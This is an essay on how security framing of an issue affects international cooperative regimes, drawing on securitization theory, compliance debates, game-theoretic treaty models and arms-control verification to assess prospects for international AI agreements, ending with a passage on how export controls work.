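# How security framing takes issues out of cooperative regimes, and what that means for AI agreements

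## Security framing, cooperative regimes and compliance tools

Governments uphold most international agreements without force. In trade, finance, aviation and environmental protection, they review each other's conduct, publish what they find, help states that struggle to comply and occasionally cut off access to markets or money. These mild tools may not be enough to uphold an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) if governments treat AI as a national security matter. A government that regards a technology as vital to its survival may refuse to discuss it with foreign officials, keep the relevant facts secret, or accept a trade penalty to stay ahead.

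How far the doubt is justified depends partly on how issues become security matters. It also depends on why states keep their agreements, which lawyers and political scientists have argued about for decades.

### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver (1995) argued that saying "security" is itself an act, like making a bet or a promise. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a full theory in *Security* (1998), the founding book of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. They treated security as a type of politics that can occur in many fields besides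 the military.

According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to securitization theory, the process starts when a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces an existential threat (a threat to its survival). The thing said to be in danger is called the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or the planet's climate. The declaration alone is called a securitizing move. To complete the process, an audience, such as the public or fellow members of an elite, must accept that the threat exists and that it calls for exceptional measures, such as special powers or the suspension of civil rights.

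A minister who tells parliament that the country will not survive unless it leads in AI is making a securitizing move. The move succeeds if parliament responds by granting powers over AI companies that it would refuse over any other industry. Baele and Thomson note in *Securitization Theory* that the outcome depends on factors such as the speaker's legitimacy and the setting. Scholars still disagree about how to tell when an audience has accepted a move, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) regard this as a serious gap in *'Securitization' revisited*.

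The theory places every issue at one of three positions on a scale. A non-politicized issue is one that governments leave alone. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so officials debate it, make decisions about it and spend money on it under the usual rules. A securitized issue is one on which leaders have gone beyond those rules. The amount of harm an issue causes does not determine its position. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet most societies take road deaths as given and have treated terrorism as a supreme threat since 2001.

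International technical bodies do nearly all their work in the middle of this scale, where bargaining, budgets and published rules are normal, so a shift to the securitized end could matter a great deal to them.

### Desecuritization

An issue can also return from security treatment to ordinary politics or technical management, a process known as desecuritization. As Lene Hansen (2012) notes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this the preferred "long-range option".

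Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", and he had several reasons for this preference. The people who declare a security problem also decide what to do about it, so a governing elite can use the label to take control of an issue and escape scrutiny. The word "security" also suggests attack and defence, with the state in charge, which suits some problems badly. Most environmental damage, for example, is unintentional, so there is no hostile intent to deter. Wæver also rejected the assumption that more security is always better. In his account, both security and insecurity involve a threat, and the difference is whether there is a response to it. He thought people were best off when they didn't need to think about an issue in those terms.

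Wæver's main example was détente, the easing of tension between East and West in Europe from the 1960s onwards. Eastern governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state. West German leaders concluded that they had to stabilize the status quo to overcome it. By removing some of the threats that Eastern governments feared, they also removed excuses for repression, and the two sides could then negotiate over which contacts counted as normal politics and which as interference. Wæver credited détente with a softening that arguably made the revolutions of 1989 easier, but not with the revolutions themselves.

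The preference has never been absolute. Some critics want governments to securitize climate change, on the ground that nothing less will mobilize enough resources.

Anyone who wants to know whether a security turn was reversed has to ask what kind of reversal took place. Hansen distinguishes four:

- change through stabilization, where officials stop speaking of an issue in security terms although the larger conflict remains, as in détente;
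- replacement, where one threat drops off the agenda because another has taken its place;
- rearticulation, where the parties resolve the danger that lay behind the original alarm;
- silencing, where the issue disappears from debate and the people at risk lose their hearing.

Only rearticulation removes the grounds for treating an issue as a security threat again. Hansen observes that a government cannot achieve this by announcing that something is no longer a threat, because the announcement still uses the language of security.

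### Cooperative regimes and facilitative forums

A cooperative regime is a set of international rules and bodies through which states pursue joint gains in one issue area. The usual academic definition, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, is "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" around which participants' expectations converge (quoted in Chayes and Chayes, *On Compliance*, 1993). Many regimes include a facilitative forum, a body that treats noncompliance mainly as a problem to solve through review, advice and assistance.

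The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members have to report each year how much of these chemicals they consume, but four years after the signing only about half had fully done so. Most of the others were developing countries, and Chayes and Chayes relate that a group of experts found them largely unable to report without technical help. The protocol was the first treaty under which the parties promised substantial money to cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

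In 1992 the parties adopted a permanent noncompliance procedure along the same lines. A state that cannot meet its obligations despite honest efforts may report itself, and other parties or the secretariat may also raise a case. A committee of ten parties then looks for an amicable solution and reports to the full meeting of the parties. The procedure exists mostly to help states comply, and the meeting can arrange assistance. It can also issue a caution or, at most, suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including trade and funding rights.

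### Why states comply: the managerial and enforcement views

Chayes and Chayes wrote the best-known defence of this way of working, now called the managerial view. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove either this assumption or its rival, that states comply only when it benefits them. They prefer their own because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance. They also argue that it is plausible, because officials save effort by following a settled rule, negotiators have already fitted the treaty to their states' interests, and governments feel some obligation to honour what they have signed.

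On this view, states rarely cheat deliberately. Most violations have other causes, such as ambiguous treaty language, a government's lack of capacity to carry out its promises, or the years it can take to make the changes a treaty requires. Rich states have capacity problems too. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest. The remedies for these problems are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. If a state still holds out, the others keep demanding reasons and challenging them until it must either conform or break the rule openly.

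Chayes and Chayes expected treaties on national security to need stricter compliance because the stakes are high. The record only partly supports this. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the national territory, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. The US government complained for years and tied the issue to progress on further arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Patient pressure therefore worked on a matter central to both countries' security, partly because the radar did not upset the main bargain that neither side would build a national missile defence.

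Proponents of the enforcement view accept the same record of good compliance but draw a different conclusion from it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare the managerial school to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose undemanding treaties, which may explain why they comply so well.

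What matters, then, is the depth of an agreement: how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use a standard model from game theory to connect depth with punishment. In simplified form, a punishment is strong enough to hold a treaty together when

D − C ≤ (C − N) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here C is a state's gain in a period when everyone complies, D is its gain in a period when it cheats, and N is what it gets in each of the T periods of punishment that follow. The factor δ is the weight the state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is what the state loses if it is caught.

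In their worked example, two states would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty, and δ is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. For larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer, and even endless punishment supports a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the finding that deeper cuts require longer punishment is meant to apply elsewhere.

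Downs and colleagues draw their evidence from treaties that others count as successes. The second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms (SALT II, signed in 1979) let the two sides' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the Montreal Protocol's emissions cuts came before ratification, and economists they cite judged that the treaty largely recorded reductions polluters were ready to make anyway. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened the penalties as they deepened the commitments.

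Downs and colleagues handle the contrary cases less convincingly. Between 1987 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and to cut strategic warheads by about 40%, with no special provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing and the country would have disarmed somewhat anyway. That is reasonable for the 1991 treaty but harder to accept for the 1987 missile treaty, which the two leaders signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

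The two views are easier to reconcile than their proponents suggest. Review and assistance may be enough for an AI agreement that asks governments to publish safety tests they already run. An agreement that asks a leading state to hold back systems it expects to give it a military advantage is much deeper, and on the enforcement view, help and persuasion will not be enough to secure compliance.

### Economic and reputational tools

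The two main kinds of compliance tools short of force are economic and reputational. Economic tools are penalties or rewards in trade, finance, technology supply or market access that depend on compliance. Reputational tools are published reviews, ratings, blacklists and criticism that damage a state's standing if it does not comply.

States often combine the threat of sanctions with diplomatic pressure. When the members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory in 1989, Japan had a legal right to opt out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and the other members signaled that they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its environment agency spoke of avoiding isolation. Chayes and Chayes describe the pressure as a mixture of the two kinds, and the episode doesn't show which one persuaded the Japanese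 government.

Both kinds of tool need information about who complies. As the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, scholars have long held that international institutions help cooperation by supplying this information, without which neither reputation nor tit-for-tat can work. Secrecy therefore weakens these tools even if no government formally objects to them.

### Four forms of withdrawal

A state can take an issue out of a cooperative regime without storming out of the room. In what follows, withdrawal means any of four things:

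- Leaving or refusing a regime. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
- Exempting security matters from it. Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows members certain actions that they consider necessary for their essential security interests.
- Moving the issue to another forum. States that export nuclear technology made a side agreement, outside the NPT itself, on what to withhold from states without nuclear weapons.
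- Staying while withholding information or participation. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, despite a promise to the Soviet Union not to hide such things from satellites.

The last of these cases ended in a reversal, because the text of SALT II banned shelters of that sort.

Such examples show what withdrawal looks like, but not that security framing causes it. Nuclear weapons were a matter of survival before anyone described them that way, and governments would probably have guarded them closely under any label. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in the record on treaties. If leaders mostly apply the security label where the stakes are already high, framing and withdrawal will occur together even if the framing has no effect. Better evidence comes from cases where the label changed but the technology did not, or where two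 governments described the same technology differently.

### Unavailable or ineffective

People who doubt that mild tools can work on security matters often conflate two claims. They say that a tool is unavailable, meaning that governments will not use or accept it, and that it is ineffective, meaning that nothing changes when governments do use it. Chayes and Chayes combine the two claims in one sentence, calling sanctions costly, hard to mobilize and "of doubtful efficacy".

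Sanctions were legal under the old GATT system but unavailable in practice, because either side in a dispute could veto the ruling. Downs and colleagues count only one use of them in GATT's whole history. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objects, so one side can no longer block it alone.

Criticism by itself was a largely ineffective compliance tool in the case of whaling. The International Whaling Commission spent years urging Japan to respect a temporary halt to the hunt, without result. Japan agreed to take part once the United States threatened trade sanctions.

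Whaling and tariffs do not affect national survival, but governments have also been willing to use economic pressure on security matters. They did so with North Korea, although the gains did not last. In the early 1990s Japan reportedly refused to consider aid or investment there until the dispute over the North's nuclear programme was settled. North Korea, under pressure from several directions, accepted international inspections in 1992, but it announced its departure from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

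Vetoes, exemptions and refusals to impose a penalty suggest that it is unavailable, but showing that it is ineffective requires cases where someone applied or threatened it. Counting sanctions cannot settle either question, because a penalty that nobody imposes may be politically impossible to impose, or it may be deterring violations. Negotiators can make an unavailable penalty usable by changing who can block it, as they did in trade, but that would not help if a government is prepared to endure the penalty.

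## What theory predicts when an issue becomes a security matter

Two bodies of theory give reasons to expect trouble when a cooperative regime takes on a security matter. Securitization theory is about what officials say and do to turn something into a security issue. Theories of cooperation are about what a state stands to lose if its partners cheat and how well it can monitor them, and their predictions don't depend on whether anyone calls the issue a security matter. The two often predict the same outcome, so a government's withdrawal from a regime doesn't by itself show which is right.

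### Exception or routine

The Copenhagen School looks for a moment when leaders declare an emergency and break the ordinary rules. Scholars of the Paris School think most security work happens without such moments. Didier Bigo, the French political scientist most closely associated with this school, studied how European governments came to treat migration as a danger. He attributed much of this to police forces, border guards, intelligence services and their suppliers, who collect data, draw up risk profiles and compete for budgets. Through this daily work they decide what counts as a threat, and they can do so without a minister ever making a speech for the public to accept or reject.

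The two schools make different predictions about a technical forum, such as an international committee of engineers that writes standards. The Copenhagen School predicts a sudden, visible change. A head of government announces that the technology is vital to the nation's survival, the legislature grants special powers, and the government orders its delegation to leave the forum, claim an exemption or take the issue elsewhere. An observer could date the break, and also its end if a later government withdrew that claim.

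If the Paris School is right, the committee keeps meeting and its agenda barely changes. But a security agency now has to approve papers before the engineers present them, some members can't get visas, and company lawyers advise staff to say nothing until they know whether a conversation needs an export licence. The delegation has less to contribute each year, though nobody has decided to withdraw. This is the fourth form of withdrawal, staying while withholding. It would also be harder to reverse, because offices, databases and clearance rules tend to outlast the people who set them up. A researcher who reads only speeches and statutes would miss these changes. More useful evidence includes who sits in the delegation, which agency clears its papers, and how many papers it submits each year.

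Both processes can run together. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) describes how the European Commission recast industrial policy as a security matter, after which member states that had long opposed intervention in markets came to find it acceptable. There was a threat and an audience, as the Copenhagen School would expect, but the change went through existing institutions and needed no new treaty. The framing worked partly because China and the United States had begun to use economic dependence as a weapon and to run industrial policies on security grounds, which gave the Commission its opening.

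### Threats and risks

Security language can present an issue as a threat or as a risk, a distinction that Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, drew in 2012 and that *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) briefly restates. A threat implies a direct chain of causes leading to harm, and people who frame an issue this way name an adversary and call for exceptional measures to stop it. Those who frame it as a risk focus on the more remote conditions that make some future harm possible, and call for precautions such as safety margins, inspections or reserves.

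Officials can often describe the same facts as a threat or as a risk. Suppose engineers find a flaw in the software that controls power grids. If officials describe it as a threat, they say a hostile intelligence service is about to exploit it. The government then keeps the details secret, may save them for its own use, and treats the other members of a technical forum as suspects. If officials describe it as a risk, they say any country's grid could fail, so it makes sense to tell foreign operators and meet in the forum to repair the flaw together.

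Much of the research using this distinction is about climate change. Thomas Diez and co-authors found that speakers combine threat and risk language and apply it to different things, including a country's territory, individual people and the planet. Mark Rhinard and co-authors have used securitization theory to study why countries prepare differently for climate change.

Framing an issue as a risk may not reliably keep it in ordinary politics. In *Emergency measures*, McDonald (2024) compares terrorism with climate change as security issues for Western states in the early twenty-first century. Both involve much uncertainty, and governments responded to both mainly by managing risk. Terrorism nevertheless became more prominent on the security agenda, although climate change is the more fundamental threat to life.

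Hobson and Corry worry instead that, because risks have no natural limit, a government that attaches security measures to them may never reach a point where it can stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies that could one day make civilization very easy to destroy. They read it as leading to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing. Risk framing seems likely to help a cooperative regime when it suggests precaution as the remedy, and much less likely to help when it suggests emergency power.

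### When humanity is the thing to protect

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than a state, such as humanity. Because the danger is shared, it might be expected to unite rival states. The political scientist Nathan Sears wanted more macrosecuritization. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humankind and warned that the usual national security frame could make the gravest dangers worse.

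In a later doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states so often fail to act on such dangers. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and then deal with it, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Within each power, some argue that the technology endangers humanity and the powers must restrain it together, while others argue that a rival endangers the nation and the technology is a means of defence. Where the second view prevails, the power fears its rival more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

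Sears thought three things determine which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, what the domestic groups promoting each account want and how much influence they have, and what political leaders believe about the threats. He developed the argument by studying the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

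This account of how good intentions get lost is persuasive, but it rests on only three cases, and its causes are hard to separate because rivalry and leaders' tendency to think in national terms reinforce each other. Rivalry also does not always prevent agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, looked beyond the US-Russian record and found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

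Calling a danger existential is also far from enough to produce a proportionate response. According to the conference paper *Exploring the intertwined history and limitations of nuclear and climate threat discourses* (2025), people describe both nuclear weapons and climate change as existential threats but don't act on a matching scale. In Copenhagen terms, speakers have made many securitizing moves, but no audience has been willing to bear the burden of the measures. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) instead seeks the remedy chiefly in restoring relations between the great powers. He also points out that national and existential security overlap, since a state can't survive the collapse of civilization.

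*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to explain why a failure can outlast the rivalry that caused it. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had built their forces and institutions around the bomb, and removing it had become costly and difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its harms are least certain.

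A second obstacle is the widely held belief that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but much worse if they happen. The chance of such a war in any one year may be low, so each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. A government could keep accepting this trade-off even if its relations with its rivals were fairly good.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist who studies the international regulation of technology, describes a similar pattern without security framing. In his account, uncertainty and unequal capacities limit cooperation between states on a new technology. These obstacles shrink with time, but meanwhile societies organize themselves around the technology as it is, which limits what new rules can achieve. If ordinary uncertainty can produce the same delay, the failure to control a dangerous technology is weak evidence that national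 security framing was to blame.

Hobson and Corry question the remedy itself. Someone has to decide who counts as humanity and which measures will protect it, and whoever does gains power. They fear that a global security elite would make these decisions from within the existing hierarchy of states, and that a dominant power could present its own interests as everyone's. They also doubt that security thinking can apply to the planet unchanged, since it developed around national sovereignty and a division between "us" and "them".

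If they are right, a humanity frame could lead states to leave a regime as well as join it, because a government that regards the frame as a rival's tool has good reason to refuse it. Their essay bases this argument on the history of the concepts and doesn't test it on a treaty. Rival powers do sometimes use such language. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has positioned itself in global debates, including those about nuclear weapons and the climate. A government's use of this language doesn't show whether the language leads it to accept limits it would otherwise refuse.

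### Grave losses and poor monitoring

In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Charles Lipson (1984) asked why states have built so many more lasting arrangements in economics than in security. The lack of a world government can't explain the difference, because it affects both fields. States in both fields can also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

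Lipson argued that betrayal in security affairs can bring a grave loss immediately, and that states often can't monitor each other well enough to see it coming. If a trading partner raises a tariff in breach of an agreement, exporters lose some sales, but the new rate is public and the injured government can retaliate. A state that disarms while its rival secretly builds weapons may not get a chance to respond.

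The political scientist Robert Jervis had already argued, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited, gain little by exploiting others, and would all be hurt by a breakdown. He added that it helps if defence has the advantage over attack and if states can tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones. Lipson thought the favourable combination of small losses from being cheated and large losses from a breakdown was more common in economic affairs than in security affairs. He also observed that as both superpowers grew more afraid of a surprise attack during the arms race of his day, cooperation on strategic weapons became harder just when they needed it most.

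Poor monitoring also undermines reciprocity, since a state may miss cheating or punish a partner that has complied. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from cheating as one condition for reciprocity to work. Opponents of the SALT II arms treaty argued that it would be difficult to monitor.

The line between economic and security issues is blurred. Economic policy can change abruptly, as it did on 15 August 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Trade barriers other than tariffs can be hard for foreigners to see, and Lipson counts making them more visible as a major achievement of the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations. A state's exposure depends on how large and fast the loss would be and whether anyone would see it coming, not on which ministry is in charge. By this measure, an agreement to exchange methods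 for testing AI systems exposes a state to very little, while an agreement to stop training more capable systems could expose it to a great deal.

### The same bargain at low and high stakes

A simple game shows how much the stakes can change the result. The numbers below are an illustration: they are invented, and only the direction of the effects carries over to real agreements. Two states decide, period after period, whether to comply with an agreement. Each can receive one of four payoffs:

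- T, if it cheats alone
- R, if both comply
- P, if neither complies
- S, if it complies and the other cheats

A state in a Prisoner's Dilemma ranks these from T (best) to S (worst). As before, its discount factor δ is the weight it gives to the future.

Suppose that one act of cheating ends the agreement for good. A state that always complies receives R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

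δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the condition that Downs and colleagues used, with endless punishment. It concerns a state that is already in the agreement. A state that is still deciding whether to join has to think about the chance q that its partner will betray it. If it looks only at a single period, joining is at least as good as staying out when

(1 − q)R + qS ≥ P

The third condition is for penalties. If cheating brings a gain G, and the others detect it with probability p and then impose a penalty F, the penalty deters a state that weighs only the expected gain and loss when

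pF ≥ G

In the table, R is 3, P is 1 and p is 0.5 throughout.

| What changes | Low stakes | Result | High stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | 5 | δ must be at least 0.50 | 10 | δ must be at least 0.78 |
| Payoff when betrayed (S) | 0 | joining pays if q is at most 0.67 | −20 | joining pays if q is at most 0.09 |
| Gain that the penalty must deter (G) | 2 | F must be at least 4 | 50 | F must be at least 100 |

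The second row is the one that supports Lipson's argument. With a higher temptation, a patient government would still keep the agreement, since 0.78 is well below the 0.95 that Downs and colleagues assumed in their tariff example. But with a severe loss from betrayal, a government that saw even a one-in-ten chance of being cheated would stay out. Economic penalties may deter the partner from cheating, but they do not repair this loss once it has happened.

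The third row shows that a penalty can be available but ineffective. Governments may be willing to impose a penalty of 4, or even 40, and still fail to deter a violation because the gain is worth 50. Secrecy raises the penalty needed at any level of stakes. If the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.1, deterring the small gain takes a penalty of 20 instead of 4, and deterring the large one takes 500 instead of 100. The penalty needed may then be so large that no government would agree to impose it, which makes an effective penalty unavailable.

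Such games have well-known limits. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists some of them: the games aren't realistic, the players may not think they are playing the same game, and an opponent may care most about keeping your score low.

### Relative gains

That last possibility has a large literature of its own. Relative gains are what one state gains compared with a rival, as distinct from what it gains in absolute terms. Joseph Grieco, who made the best-known case for their importance in the 1980s, wrote a state's satisfaction with an outcome as

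U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much it minds the difference.

In the low-stakes game, where T is 5 and S is 0, setting k to 1 doesn't change the values of the outcomes in which both states do the same thing. They stay at 3 and 1 because there is no gap between the players. Cheating alone is now worth 10, since the state values its 5-point lead as well as its own 5 points, and being betrayed is worth −5. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.78, as in the high-stakes game, and the tolerable chance of betrayal falls from 0.67 to 0.25. These thresholds change only because the state now cares how its payoff compares with its partner's, since the technology and the treaty are the same as before.

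Unequal benefits can spoil an agreement even if nobody cheats. If the treaty gives this state 3 and its rival 5, the state values the result at 1, which is no better than having no treaty.

The main objection is that k, the weight states give to relative gains, is often close to zero. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could turn it into military force at acceptable cost, and otherwise have little reason to. On this view, concern about relative gains comes from the danger of war and is not a separate motive. That would explain why allies worry little about who profits more from trade. It also means that a technology can be easy to share with one country and hard to share with another, which no measure of the technology's own importance would predict.

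### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't fully explain why states avoid arms control, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let foreign inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how weak the army has become. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough for the other side to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side could gain by attacking or by building up its own arms.

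Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. In some cases the watching state can see enough with its own spies and satellites. An agreement without inspections is then possible if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (value the deal saves) ≥ δ × λ × (advantage from new arms) − (cost of arming)

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new arms, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose, which rises with better monitoring. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which rises when the weapon is more decisive.

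The strictest limits can be the hardest to verify. An agreement that allows a technically advanced state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when the state is allowed a hundred.

When spies and satellites are not enough, the parties need inspections, and these create the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman find that the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting the weapon was, if inspectors could see everything about the forbidden weapon and nothing else. With such monitoring, a cheater would be no better off militarily than it would have been without the agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. A grave potential loss therefore rules out cooperation only when the monitoring that would prevent it is too dangerous for the state that has to admit the monitors. This corrects a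 simple reading of Lipson, in which the potential loss is enough by itself.

How dangerous inspections are to the inspected state depends partly on what the agreement limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors can confine their visits to them. Turning the material into a bomb is small-scale work that could be done at many military bases, and inspecting all of those would expose much more. The danger also depends on the state. A country with a free press and civilian-owned factories has fewer secrets for an inspector to come across than one where the army runs the plants and the government hides the condition of the economy.

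Coe and Vaynman test the idea on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections. The most successful agreements of those years covered large warships, which each country's spies could count in the shipyards. The US and Soviet governments later limited mostly what they could monitor themselves, although they accepted inspections that seemed to pose little danger.

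Iraq fits the trade-off less neatly than the other cases, because its leaders planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so foreign distrust had a basis apart from the lack of access. But the trade-off does explain why a state with no banned weapons would block the inspectors who could have confirmed that it had none, which a theory based on bad faith alone would not.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to dual-use technology. They expect the prospects for arms control to depend on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two forms are alike, and close inspection reveals more about the rest of a country's military and economy when the technology is widely used. Where both problems occur, they expect a "dead zone"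 in which arms control fails.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, dividing some into periods, and five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider seriously flawed because it lacks adequate verification. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military, but few other activities depend on it, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. AI software looks closer to the dead zone, since companies and armies can run much the same models for very different purposes.

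The trade-off applies to milder tools as well as formal inspections. A facilitative forum relies on members to report on themselves and answer questions. A state that intends to comply may still withhold honest answers if they would show a rival where to strike or what to copy.

### Stakes or framing

According to theories of cooperation, high stakes could lead a country to withdraw from an agreement even without security framing, because they make agreements that expose it to betrayal a bad bargain. If the same stakes also lead officials to speak of survival, they are a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the framing and the withdrawal.

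However, framing may change the quantities in the bargain, so the stakes cannot be assumed to be fixed. An official who persuades colleagues to measure success by the lead over a rival raises k. A rule that classifies test results lowers p, the chance that others will detect cheating. Intelligence agencies that describe a partner as an enemy raise the estimate of q. Even if all these values were unfavourable on the day a government withdrew, a historian would still need to know how they became unfavourable.

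The most direct test is a case where a technology's label changes but the technology doesn't. A new government might relabel it for unrelated reasons, or a court might move it from one legal category to another. If participation in the regime changes with the label, framing probably matters. McDonald's comparison of terrorism and climate change supplies the first half of such a test, because it shows that security attention doesn't simply track the danger to life, but it doesn't show how that attention affected cooperation.

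The opposite test is to hold the security framing constant and vary the technology. Vaynman and Volpe offer two good cases, and in both the United States and the Soviet Union regarded the missiles as a matter of survival. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its long-range missiles. The United States would not agree to a missile freeze without inspections of both programmes, the Soviet government refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known open pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

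Space weapons followed the opposite course. In the 1960s it was fairly easy to tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but did not provide for verification. Spacecraft later became versatile enough that the same vehicle could repair a satellite or sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

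The first round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two superpowers had signed SALT II that June, which weakens the usual explanation that worsening relations between them were to blame. The two histories are strong evidence that visibility can decide the outcome even while governments continue to treat the issue as a security matter. They are weaker evidence about technical forums, where governments may never have treated the subject as a military one before.

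Reversals are informative too, provided that one knows what changed first:

- If a government drops the security label and returns to the regime while the technology is as important as before, framing is the likelier cause.
- If it returns while still using the label, because satellites or a better counting rule have made cheating visible, the obstacle was information.
- If it drops the label only after the technology has become commonplace, lower stakes may explain both changes.
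- If it drops the label but security agencies go on vetting every paper, the Paris School has the better account.

Changes of leadership seem a natural place to look for reversals, but they need careful interpretation. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic upheavals, including leadership transitions and social unrest, can make agreements possible. In her account, states that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensively monitored ones.

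A new leader may describe an issue in new terms, but also gives foreign governments a reason to revise their estimate of the chance of betrayal. Dated records of internal deliberations could help separate the effect of the new language from that of the revised estimate, if they show whether officials proposed returning to the regime before or after they changed their assessment of the other side.

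## Export controls and the bodies that write technical standards

Export-control agencies publish dated rules, often with their reasons and a summary of the objections they received. These records show what companies and officials did before and after a security label changed, and whether they returned to their earlier practices once the government loosened the rules.

### How an export control works

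An export control is a rule against sending certain things abroad without the government's permission. Whether a company needs permission depends on the item, its destination and who will use it.

To control exports, governments start with a list of items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) lists the European Union's dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) in ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Many entries depend on technical measurements, so an exporter can check a product against them. One measure for computers, for example, is how fast they add and multiply numbers of at least 64 bits. If the product is on the list, the exporter has to apply for a licence.

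Controls also cover knowledge. The EU list includes the technology needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, but not basic scientific research or information already in the public domain. US rules cover technology shared in speech as well as in writing, so an engineer who explains a design to a foreign colleague may be exporting it.

The United States also controls exports by end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US technology. According to the bureau's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), officials can add an organisation if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

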